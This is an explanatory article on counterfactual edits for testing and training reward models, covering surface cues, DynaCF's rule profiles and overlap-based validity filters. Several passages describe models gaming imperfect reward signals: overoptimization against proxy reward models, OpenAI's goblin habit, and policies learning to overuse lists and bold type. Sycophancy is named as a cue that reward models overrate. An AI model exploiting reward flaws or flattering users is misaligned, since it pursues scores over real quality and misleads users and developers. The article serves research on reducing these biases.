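# Counterfactual examples for training reward models: rule-based edits, validity checks and rewriting by language models

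## Reward models, surface cues and counterfactual pairs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a single score, which should be higher for responses people would judge to be better. Developers use these scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from examples of human choices, which contain patterns that have little to do with quality. For example, the preferred response also tends to be longer or to have bullet points. A counterfactual example is an edited copy of a response that changes one such feature and keeps the rest the same. Researchers use these copies to test which features affect a reward model's scores, and sometimes to train the model not to rely on the irrelevant ones.

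### From choices to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of collecting them: people read a prompt and two responses, then pick the better one or rate how strongly they prefer it. Often a language model chooses instead. The labels are noisy either way. *RewardBench* notes that on some older test sets of human preferences, labellers disagree so much that no reward model can exceed 60 to 70% accuracy.

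To build the reward model, developers copy a language model, swap its last layer (the one that predicts the next word) for a layer that outputs one number, and train the result on the pairs. The standard training objective comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It needs one quantity, the margin:

margin = score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response

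The Bradley-Terry model turns the margin into a probability that the chosen response wins, using the logistic function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m). The loss for the pair is then

loss = −log σ(margin)

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The margin is 1.0, the preference probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, which means widening margins, and the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the adjustment. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score does not change it. It also doesn't depend on why the chosen response won, so any feature that helps to tell chosen responses from rejected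 ones will lower it.

Even a few misjudgements by a reward model can do harm, because developers optimise for its scores rather than just reading them. They either train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or have it write *n* responses and keep the top scorer (best-of-n sampling). Both methods search for high scores, so they will find the responses that the reward model overrates.

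Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the harm from optimising too far against an imperfect reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score fitted the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that value.

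More preference pairs help with this, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. This is a favourable case, because the labels in this set-up follow the gold score apart from random noise. If the labels systematically favour longer answers, collecting more of them will not average the error away.

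Something like this happened in OpenAI's deployed models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal (not necessarily a reward model of the kind described here) meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem that contained neither word. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to responses without that personality.

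### Surface cues and core content

Take the prompt "How many minutes are there in a day?" and this answer:

> Great question! A day has 24 hours of 60 minutes each, so the answer is **1,440 minutes**. Hope that helps!

The core content, which should determine the answer's quality, is the multiplication and its result, 1,440. The greeting, the bold type, the sign-off and the extra length they add are surface cues, which are features of presentation that can predict the preference label without making the response better. The distinction is not always this clear. If the user asked for a table, formatting is part of the content, and a longer explanation may be better because it explains more.

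Suppose that in 80 of every 100 preference pairs the chosen response is the longer one, and that a reward model ignores the words and gives the longer response a bonus of b points. Its margin is +b in 80 pairs and −b in 20. The average loss is lowest at b = log(80/20) = 1.39, where it is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. This is a large improvement, even though the model cannot tell an answer of 1,440 from one of 1,400. A real reward model also reads the words, but as long as it reads them imperfectly, length provides extra information about the label, and using it lowers the loss further.

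Real datasets have similar but less extreme gaps. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted words in about 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS-Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots, and reported the results in *From Lists to Emojis*. Preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239.

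A few biased pairs can teach a reward model to favor a surface cue. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. When two versions of a response differed only in that one had a list, the model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, close to chance. After they added a further 0.7% of pairs in which the list version always won, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold type raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Language models that they then trained against such biased reward models used lists and bold type even more than before.

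### Changing one thing

A gap in the data does not show whether a particular reward model relies on the cue. Perhaps the longer answers were better, and the model scores them higher for that reason. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training reward models, treats a longer or better-formatted chosen response as harmless if the model still prefers it once the length or formatting is neutralised. OpenAI's audit could not quite isolate the effect of goblins, since two outputs for the same problem, one with a goblin and one without, will usually differ in other ways as well. Isolating that effect requires taking one output and changing only the goblin.

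A counterfactual is a version of a response in which one chosen feature is changed and everything else is meant to stay the same, although edits have side effects. Whether and how the reward model's score should change depends on which feature was edited.

A *cue counterfactual* changes only surface cues. For the example above, it could read "A day has 24 hours of 60 minutes each, so the answer is 1,440 minutes." The answer is equally good, so the score should not change. A *content counterfactual* keeps the greeting, the bold type and the sign-off but gives the answer as 1,400 minutes, so the score should drop. Both tests are necessary, because a reward model that returned 3.0 for every response would pass every cue test.

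In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give an example with both sorts of edit. They asked for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat and scored three responses with a published reward model. The correct response, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the response false but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause of padding about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version's score by 0.19, to 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct response has about a 46% chance of beating the longer false one. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the failure.

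Developers can use counterfactuals as training data or as probes. Counterfactuals used for training need labels. For a content counterfactual, the original is labelled chosen and the corrupted copy rejected. For a cue counterfactual, neither version is better, so the natural choice is a tie label, which means that the two responses should get the same score. Developers score probes to see how the reward model reacts, and never use them as training examples. DynaCF uses counterfactuals as probes, although the reaction determines how much weight the original pair gets in training. A botched edit can teach the reward model something false if it is mislabelled and used for training, or give a misleading reading of a model that may be fine if it is used as a probe.

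### Three benchmarks

Three public test sets appear often in work on reward models. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores a verified better response above a worse one, across chat, safety and reasoning prompts. RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), measures how well a reward model picks the one good response among four. Its separate "Ties" section checks whether equally correct answers ("red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow) get similar scores, all above the wrong ones. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model can spot subtle errors when responses vary in style.

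RM-Bench is the one that bears most directly on surface cues. Each of its roughly 1,330 prompts comes with three correct and three incorrect responses: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (the markup that produces bold type, headings and lists). Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits, here in the plain wording that Miao, Liang and Du (2026) use in *AdaJudge*:

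- Easy: the correct response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: both have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that relies on style will do well on Easy and badly on Hard. One strong 2024 model scored 89.0% on Easy but 46.6% on Hard, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The style versions are themselves counterfactuals written by a language model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o strip the Markdown from the detailed responses and then summarise the plain text. In the chat portion, the summaries of correct responses average 40 tokens (words or word pieces), against 351 for the plain text. Cutting that much surely removes some content along with the padding. The correct response in each pair is still correct, so the benchmark's labels hold, but the responses in a Hard comparison can differ in substance as well as style.

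### Where the idea came from

Training on minimally revised text took shape in text classification. Classifiers trained on ordinary film reviews tend to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, although both words describe genre. To address this problem in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowd workers to rewrite about 2,400 reviews. Each new version had to be coherent and have the opposite sentiment, with no changes beyond those needed to reverse it. Workers inserted sarcasm, swapped adjectives and changed ratings, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, but kept the genre, the plot and most of the wording. The rewritten reviews are content counterfactuals in the terms used above.

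They then trained several kinds of classifier on the original reviews, the revised reviews, or both. The table gives the accuracy (%) of two of them on each kind of test review. One is a support vector machine (SVM), a simple linear classifier that uses word counts, and the other is BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
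|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. The SVM trained on revised reviews had a similar gap in the other direction, and the one trained on both did well on both. The bottom row is the important control, since it shows that doubling the number of original reviews barely helps on revised ones. On original reviews, each classifier was a point or two less accurate with the mixed training set than with the same number of originals. BERT had a much smaller gap to begin with, which Kaushik and colleagues suggest may come from the wider range of text used in its pretraining. The mixed set also helped BERT on text from other sources, raising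 its accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 80.0% to 85.1%.

The inference examples gave a starker result. The classifier is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers already knew that the label could often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A small network given only the hypotheses got 69% right, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise one sentence and leave the other unchanged, so that the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. Other workers checked the revisions, and the team discarded about 9% of the data.

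BERT trained on 1,670 original examples scored 72.2% on original test examples and 39.7% on those with revised premises. Training on the full 500,000 originals raised the score on revised premises to 54.3%, while adding 6,600 revised examples to the original 1,670 raised it to 64.6%. Adding the revised examples therefore helped more than using the full original set, at least on test cases edited in the same way.

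Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on counterfactual pairs works. A word like "horror" stays in the revised review while the label is reversed, so the word doesn't predict the label across the two versions. They also use a small regression model to explain why classifiers pick up such words. In the model, a causal feature determines the label, and a second, irrelevant feature is correlated with the causal one. If both are measured exactly, the regression gives the irrelevant feature a weight of zero. If the causal feature is measured with error, the irrelevant one gets a nonzero weight, whose size grows with the error. They argue that a network trained on limited data is much like a regression with noisy measurements. That seems to fit reward models rather well, since a proof's correctness is much harder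 to judge from the text than its length.

Two findings from this work suggest that the edits themselves need care. BERT could learn to tell original reviews from revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, so even human editors told to change as little as possible left traces. And when Kaushik and colleagues replaced the human revisions with output from automatic style-transfer programs, the resulting BERT classifiers did worse on Amazon reviews, by 4.9 to 21.5 percentage points. Those programs were far weaker than current language models, so we can't infer much from the size of that gap about what a good rewriter could do today.

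Human editing is slow and expensive, however. The workers took about five minutes per review and earned 65 cents for it, even though the researchers had already dropped the longest fifth of the reviews. One preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues examined has 700,000 pairs. Revising one response in each pair at the same rate would cost about $455,000 and take about 58,000 hours, which largely explains why people who build reward models have looked to fixed rules and language models for their edits.

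## Rule-based edits for chat, mathematics and code

A rule-based edit is a change that a program makes by a fixed procedure, such as deleting every pair of double asterisks or replacing one listed phrase with another. Nobody has to read the responses, so making 700,000 pairs takes little more effort than making 2,000. Some of the oldest rules swap gendered words. Even these simple rules have produced errors, and rules for greetings, headings and code comments can fail in similar ways.

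### Swapping gendered words

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same thing, for example whether "she" is the doctor or the nurse. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested three programs for this task and found that all of them did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for an occupation. In the standard training text, over 80% of the people mentioned with a gendered pronoun were male, so the team made a second copy with the genders reversed and retrained two of the programs on both copies. Together with a correction to the word representations the programs used, this nearly closed the gap. For the best program, the gap fell from 27.2 points to 2.1 on the harder kind of test sentence, while its score on ordinary text fell only slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5.

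Five crowd workers marked phrases from a sample of the text as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. The researchers compared each phrase with its rewrite and kept the differences as rules that a program could apply automatically, such as changing "she" to "he", "mother" to "father" and "Mr." to "Mrs." If the workers had rewritten a word in several ways, the researchers used the most common version. Names needed separate treatment, because changing only the pronoun in "John went to his house" gives "John went to her house", which makes it unclear whose house it is. The program therefore replaced names with codes before applying the rules, so the sentence became "E1 went to her house".

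Majority voting could not determine the replacement for "her", which corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" and to "his" in "her house". Zhao and colleagues chose between them using part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him". A word list with only one replacement for "her" would get one of the two wrong.

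Rule-based edits can also fail when the result is grammatical. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which named the technique counterfactual data augmentation, left a gendered word alone if it referred to a named person, because replacing "queen" with "king" in a passage about Queen Elizabeth makes the passage false. A literature review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), mentions the change from "she gave birth" to "he gave birth". Changing "Mr." to "Mrs." also makes an off-target change, meaning one that the edit was not supposed to make, because "Mrs." usually implies that the person is or has been married and "Mr." does not.

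In languages with grammatical gender, changing a noun's gender also requires changing the words that agree with it. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, give the Spanish example "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer). Replacing "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" leaves the article and the adjective masculine, when the correct phrase is "la ingeniera experta". Their program parses the sentence, labels each word's gender and number, and changes the label on one noun. It then uses a statistical model to infer which other labels must change, and produces the form of each word that matches its label.

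They also measured how bad swaps affect a model trained on them. They trained language models on Wikipedia text, either unedited or with edited copies added, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to grammatical and ungrammatical phrases about a good engineer. A score of zero means both are equally likely. The model trained on the original text scored 3.25, the one trained with simple word swaps scored 0.25, and the one trained with the four-step edits scored 4.05. After the simple swaps, the model assigned a slightly higher probability to "el ingeniera bueno" than to the correct "el ingeniero bueno". The swaps were meant to reduce the model's preference for the male engineer, but they did not do so in this example.

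As a baseline, Zmigrod and colleagues also wrote agreement rules for Spanish by hand. When these rules changed a word's gender label, the change was right 97% of the time, but they made only 51% of the changes that were needed. The statistical model was right 93% of the time and made 74% of them. Hand-written rules tend to be accurate but miss many cases, because people write them only for the clear cases. A missed change leaves a Spanish sentence ungrammatical, but missing a surface cue usually does less damage. If a rule fails to recognise a greeting, for example, the greeting stays and the copy is closer to the original than intended.

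### The default profile: chat and safety

DynaCF, the training method from Liu, Miao and colleagues that uses counterfactuals as probes, edits only the chosen response in each pair. It has three sets of rules, called profiles: a default for chat and safety prompts, one for mathematics and one for code.

The profiles are separate because the same character can be formatting in one place and content in another. Asterisks mark emphasis in Markdown and multiplication in arithmetic, so a program that strips Markdown can turn 24\*60\*60 into 246060. A line that starts with a hash sign is a heading in Markdown and a comment in Python.

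The prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" and the chosen response below, with its Markdown marks visible, illustrate how the default profile works. This example and the ones after it are illustrations, not items from the paper.

```
Great question! Here is everything you need to know.

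## Boiling an egg

- **Soft yolk:** 6 minutes
- **Hard yolk:** 10 minutes

Start timing once the water boils. Trust me, this method is
absolutely foolproof. In short, boil it for 6 minutes for a soft
yolk and 10 minutes for a hard one.
```

The default profile has four operations, each of which can produce its own counterfactual:

- The formatting edit removes emphasis, headings, bullets, numbering and surplus blank lines. Here `- **Soft yolk:** 6 minutes` becomes "Soft yolk: 6 minutes", and "Boiling an egg" loses its hash signs.
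- The tone edit replaces confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral wording. "Great question!" disappears, and "Trust me, this method is absolutely foolproof" becomes "This method usually works".
- The verbosity edit removes repeated sentences, redundant summaries and filler. It deletes "Here is everything you need to know" and the whole sentence that begins with "In short".
- The length edit shortens redundant text and keeps the main answer. One possible result is "Soft yolk: 6 minutes. Hard yolk: 10 minutes. Start timing once the water boils."

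DynaCF makes the length edit only if the chosen response is substantially longer than the rejected one. Suppose "substantially" meant at least 1.5 times as long. The chosen response above has 51 words. If the rejected response were "Boil it for 8 minutes, then put it in cold water", which has 11 words, the program would shorten the chosen one. If the rejected response had 45 words, the program would skip the length edit and make the other three.

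This condition, the length gate, makes sense because a response with little or no extra length can't have won because of it. The gate also limits the use of shortening, the riskiest edit in the profile. Shortening is harder for a program than recognising an asterisk, which it can do with certainty, because it requires judging which sentences the reader could do without.

The four edits partly overlap. Removing filler also shortens a response, and the description of the verbosity edit includes no length gate. If removing the "In short" sentence lowers the score, the reward model may have been rewarding either summaries or length.

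The tone edit is the one most likely to change the meaning. "Usually works" is a weaker claim than "absolutely foolproof". The difference hardly matters in advice about eggs, but safety prompts use the same profile, and a firm tone is often part of safety advice. If a rule softened "Never mix bleach with ammonia" to "It is best not to mix bleach with ammonia", a good reward model should give the second version a lower score. The edit would then make a sensible judgement look like a bias towards confident language.

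Formatting edits have a milder version of this problem. A program that strips the marks from a list leaves a row of fragments, where a person who decided against a list would have written sentences. The two cooking times above are still easy to read after this edit, but a table comparing six phones on five features would become a jumble, and the score could fall just because the text is hard to read.

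### The mathematics profile

The mathematics profile is more cautious, because numbers, equations and derivations are usually core content. Its three basic operations neutralise tone, remove headings and emphasis, and delete preambles such as greetings and lead-in text. A fourth operation applies all three together. Take the prompt "A train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed?" and this response:

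```
Certainly! Let's dive into this exciting problem together.

### Solution

Speed is distance divided by time, so the speed is 150 / 2.5 = **60**.

The average speed is undoubtedly 60 km/h.
```

The tone edit deletes "exciting" and "undoubtedly". The light formatting edit removes the hash signs before "Solution" and the asterisks around 60. The preamble edit deletes the first line. The combined edit gives:

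Speed is distance divided by time, so the average speed is 150 / 2.5 = 60 km/h.

The combined version could reveal a reward model that responds to a generally polished style, even if it barely responds to any one of the three cues. It can't show which cues mattered, but the separate edits help identify them.

Two default operations, the verbosity and length rules, are omitted here because they could delete necessary content. In the example, a verbosity rule could classify the last sentence as a redundant summary, since the number 60 has already appeared, and delete the only sentence that gives the answer with its units. A length rule could drop a step of a proof. The formatting rule is also narrowed to headings and emphasis. It leaves numbering unchanged so that later phrases such as "from steps 1 and 2" still refer to the right steps.

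Preambles are the hardest part of this profile to handle safely. "Let's begin by looking at the problem" is padding, but "Let x be the number of apples" defines a symbol that the rest of the solution needs. Both start with "Let" and appear in the same position, so a pattern that is too broad would delete both. DynaCF checks the validity of every edited copy before using it, with stricter requirements for mathematics and code, but a pattern that matches only the padding is better because the check might miss the mistake.

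### The code profile

The code profile has the most operations because a coding answer usually mixes a program with text about the program. The rules are meant to preserve the code's logic, its variables and the way other code calls it. Suppose that the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, and that the chosen response begins with "Here is the solution:" followed by this code:

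```python
def largest(numbers):
    # Warning: an empty list raises an IndexError
    best = numbers[0]
    # Loop over the numbers
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n

    return best
```

Below the code it continues:

> This function goes through the list and keeps the largest number seen so far. It is the most efficient solution possible. Let's prove that it works! `largest([3, 9, 4])` returns 9.

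The table gives the six operations and a plausible result of each.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce prose outside the code block | "This function goes through the list and keeps the largest number seen so far." | Deleted |
| Remove obvious or wordy comments | `# Loop over the numbers` | Deleted, while the warning about empty lists stays |
| Remove wrapper phrases and list marks around code | "Here is the solution:" | Deleted |
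| Normalise spacing | Three blank lines before `return best` | One blank line |
| Remove unsupported claims about efficiency | "It is the most efficient solution possible." | Deleted |
| Reduce the presentation of tests and examples | "Let's prove that it works! `largest([3, 9, 4])` returns 9." | "`largest([3, 9, 4])` returns 9." |

In the last row, the edit removes only the lead-in. Deleting the whole test would also delete its numbers, and DynaCF rejects a code edit that removes any numbers.

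Fixed rules work well for wrapper phrases and blank lines, because a program can find them without understanding the text. The other operations require judging whether something is "obvious" or "unsupported", and pattern matching cannot determine whether a claim about efficiency is supported. A program can delete sentences that contain "most efficient" or "runs in linear time", but some of those sentences will be true. If the user asked how fast the function is, the rule will have deleted part of the answer.

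Comments raise a similar difficulty. DynaCF is supposed to keep warnings, edge cases and invariants (conditions that must stay true while the program runs). A rule that looks for words such as "warning" or "must" would miss a comment like `# fails on empty lists`, which is a warning but contains neither word.

Even finding the comments requires knowing the programming language. Two slashes begin a comment in JavaScript but divide and round down in Python. A hash sign begins a comment in Python, but in C it begins lines such as `#include <stdio.h>`, without which many programs won't compile. This matters for DynaCF because its training data, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 14 programming languages, and only 38% of the code samples are in Python.

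DynaCF keeps at most four counterfactuals per sample under the default and mathematics profiles, and at most six under the code profile. These caps limit the extra computation, since the reward model has to score every counterfactual. An ordinary preference pair takes two scores, while a code pair with six counterfactuals takes eight. The caps equal the number of operations in each profile, so they would rarely exclude anything unless a single operation can produce several versions.

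### Whether the cues are only surface cues

All three profiles assume that the edits remove features that shouldn't affect the score. The instructions behind the training labels only partly support this assumption. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments to be readable, and to generally prefer responses that were more readable because they used paragraphs, lists or tables well. A reward model that gives a lower score after an edit removes useful comments or a helpful list may be scoring as the annotators were told to.

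Length is a safer target. Under the same guidelines, it should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, although annotators could use it to break ties. But the guidelines count irrelevant or repeated material against a response, so a well-made verbosity edit should raise the score a little. "The score should not change" is therefore only an approximation, and it fits a greeting better than it fits a comment or a repeated paragraph.

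Wang and colleagues divide the dataset into General, STEM, Code and Multilingual subsets. These don't correspond to the three profiles, so DynaCF needs another way to choose the rules for each sample. For instance, a chemistry answer full of equations would probably be safer under the mathematics profile than under the default one.

The other problem is language. The Multilingual subset holds about a fifth of the 40,476 samples and covers 13 languages, with Chinese the most common. Rules for Markdown marks work in any of them, but a list of English filler phrases matches nothing in a Chinese response. Translating the list would help, but replacing words in Spanish brings back the problem with grammatical agreement from the gender swaps.

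### What rules offer and which cues they miss

A rule always makes the same edit to the same response. If a developer notices that a rule has removed the asterisks from a multiplication, they can find the pattern responsible, correct it and rerun it over the whole dataset. Rule-based edits also don't require another language model, which might introduce its own phrasing into the copies. They leave text that matches no pattern unchanged.

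But this consistency also means that a faulty rule makes the same mistake wherever its pattern appears, while a human editor's mistakes vary from one text to the next. The Spanish word swaps repeatedly produced the same agreement error, and the language model learned it.

Rule-based edits are also consistent only when the same program makes them. The DynaCF paper explains what each operation is for and gives a few examples, such as the wrapper phrase "here is the solution", but it doesn't list every phrase that the rules match. Two teams that wrote their own versions from the paper would probably agree on the formatting edits but differ on tone and redundant summaries. They would need the original patterns to reproduce the original edits exactly.

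Even long phrase lists cannot detect some cues. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They measured length by counting tokens and used a yes-or-no test for lists, but vagueness has no comparable marker. One of their vague responses reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Every word in it could appear in a good answer. The more specific version mentions visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes risk. No rule could produce that version from the vague one, because the vague one doesn't contain those details.

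Rule-based edits can target some sycophancy. A tone rule could catch "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", which appears in their example, but a response can also agree with the user without a stock phrase. One of their test questions is "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" A response could open with "Much of it does take less skill" and flatter the user's opinion without using any word a rule would list. To recognise this, a program has to compare the response with the prompt, whereas DynaCF's tone edit works from the wording of the response.

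Rules can replace only some jargon. A glossary could change "adipocyte" to "fat cell", but simplifying "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" would require rewriting the sentence. In a reply to a doctor, the technical term may be the right one.

These gaps matter more because reward models handle some of the missing cues poorly. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, with 100 pairs per feature, and compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and for jargon, but on only about 15% for list structure. A language model wrote the pairs, so they may differ in other ways too. Still, reward models in this test were closest to human judgement on formatting, which is the cue that fixed rules edit most reliably.

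## Checking that an edit kept the content

A validity check is a test that a candidate counterfactual must pass before use. For a cue counterfactual, the check should establish that the surface cue changed and that the core content stayed the same.

An edit might be meant to remove the greeting and the bold type from the response "Great question! You should **never** mix bleach with ammonia." If it removes only the greeting, the advice is intact but the bold type remains, and a biased reward model can look unbiased because its score hardly changes. If it removes both cues but also deletes "never", the response becomes "You should mix bleach with ammonia". A sound reward model can then look biased because it correctly gives the dangerous advice a lower score.

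Both failures turn up when people inspect edits. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes content counterfactuals, which are edits meant to damage the reasoning in scientific papers. Annotators found that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended, but only 79.4% were minimal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DynaCF's rule-based edits may alter useful information or leave part of the cue in place.

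Most automatic checks measure how similar the edited response is to the original. Similarity is only a proxy for kept content, and it doesn't show whether the edit changed the cue it was meant to change. An unedited copy is the most similar of all, so requiring more similarity favours edits that change very little.

A filter can test for the cue directly. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, add a surface cue to the rejected response in a preference pair. They keep the result only if the cue is present and the chosen response is still substantively better. The second condition is looser than "the content did not change", but it is enough to justify the label on their training pairs. (Filters can have other aims too: Crome, a method described later, uses one to select informative pairs.)

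### DynaCF's filter

DynaCF's filter takes each candidate in turn and applies these steps:

1. Discard the candidate if it is empty or identical to the original.
2. Measure its token overlap with the original. Discard it if the overlap is below 0.55 under the default profile, 0.75 under the code profile or 0.85 under the mathematics profile.
3. Under the mathematics and code profiles, discard it if any number from the original is missing.

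The reward model scores the candidates that remain. Some samples have none left, and a later section covers what happens to them.

Only the first step concerns the cue, and it requires only that the copy differ from the original. A response with five headings and twelve bold phrases would pass after losing one blank line. A stronger test for formatting would be easy to write. A program could count the Markdown marks before and after the edit and reject the copy if any remain. For length, it could check that the edited response is about as long as the rejected one. Tone is harder to check, because a program that missed a flattering phrase during editing can't be relied on to detect it afterwards.

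Liu and colleagues set stricter overlap thresholds for mathematics and code because small edits there can change whether an answer is correct. But overlap is averaged over the whole response, so a small edit barely lowers it. An edit that replaces one word passes even the 0.85 threshold if the response has at least 13 distinct words, whichever common formula the program uses. A higher threshold allows fewer words to change, so an important word is less likely to be among them, but a single bad change can still pass.

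### What "token overlap" means

The DynaCF paper gives thresholds for token overlap but no formula. Three formulas are common:

- Share kept = shared tokens / tokens in the original
- Jaccard = shared tokens / tokens that appear in either version
- Dice = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the original + tokens in the edited version)

Suppose an answer has 100 distinct tokens and an edit deletes 50 of them. The share kept and Jaccard are both 50/100 = 0.50, because the edit adds no new tokens. Dice is 100/150 = 0.67. Under the default threshold of 0.55, the edit passes only if Dice is used.

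The formulas also give different results when an edit replaces words. If it swaps 10 of the 100 tokens for new ones, the share kept and Dice are both 0.90, but Jaccard is 90/110 = 0.82. Under the mathematics profile, this edit would fail with Jaccard but pass with the other two.

For edits that only delete, the choice of formula determines how much a program may remove:

| Profile | Threshold | Most it can delete (share kept or Jaccard) | Most it can delete (Dice) |
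|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.55 | 45% | 62% |
| Code | 0.75 | 25% | 40% |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 15% | 26% |

These limits matter most for the length edit. To remove a length advantage completely, the program has to cut the chosen response to the length of the rejected one. The shortened version can pass only if the chosen response was at most 1.8 times as long as the rejected one when measured by share kept, or 2.6 times when measured by Dice. Fully shortened versions therefore cannot pass for the pairs with the largest length gaps.

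The result also depends on how the program counts repeated tokens. Suppose a response consists of the same 40-word paragraph twice and the verbosity rule deletes one copy. If the program counts every token, the share kept is 0.50 and the edit fails. If it counts only distinct tokens, the share kept is 1.00.

### Hard cases

The table shows the filter applied to five edits. The egg answer and the train solution come from the previous section. The word counts include repeats and ignore punctuation.

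| Edit | Share kept | Dice | Filter | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the egg answer from 51 words to 14 | 0.27 | 0.43 | Rejects | Kept |
| Delete the 8-word preamble from the 29-word train solution | 0.72 | 0.84 | Rejects | Kept |
| Delete "Step 2" from a heading in a 200-word proof | 0.99 | 0.99 | Rejects | Kept |
| Delete "not" from a 100-word chat answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | Accepts | Reversed |
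| Change "400 mg" to "400 g" in a 100-word answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | Accepts | Dose 1,000 times too large |

The filter gets all five wrong. The shortened egg answer keeps both cooking times and the instruction on when to start timing, but the filter rejects it because most of the original was padding. In general, the more padding a response has, the less of it the program can remove.

Whether the train solution passes depends on how the program counts tokens. Its Dice score is 0.84, just under the threshold of 0.85, but it would be 0.86 if the program also counted free-standing symbols such as "=". The result also depends on length. With the same eight-word preamble, a response needs at least 54 words, including the preamble, to pass by share kept, and at least 31 to pass by Dice. The filter therefore favours longer responses, regardless of whether the edit was good.

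The "Step 2" edit fails the number check because it removes the 2, even though losing the label does no harm if the proof never refers back to it. If the proof contains another 2, the result depends on whether the program compares distinct numbers or counts each occurrence. The check is still sensible for mathematics, where a missing number is more likely to be a coefficient than a label. But it checks only that the numbers are present, so changing "x > 5" to "x < 5" passes, as does changing 150 / 2.5 to 2.5 / 150.

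DynaCF's rules would rarely delete "not" by itself, but a carelessly written rule can have the same effect. If a list of intensifiers included "by no means", removing it from "This is by no means safe" would leave "This is safe". The unit change passes under every profile because the number 400 is unchanged. A change from 400 mg to 4,000 mg would also pass under the default profile, which has no number check.

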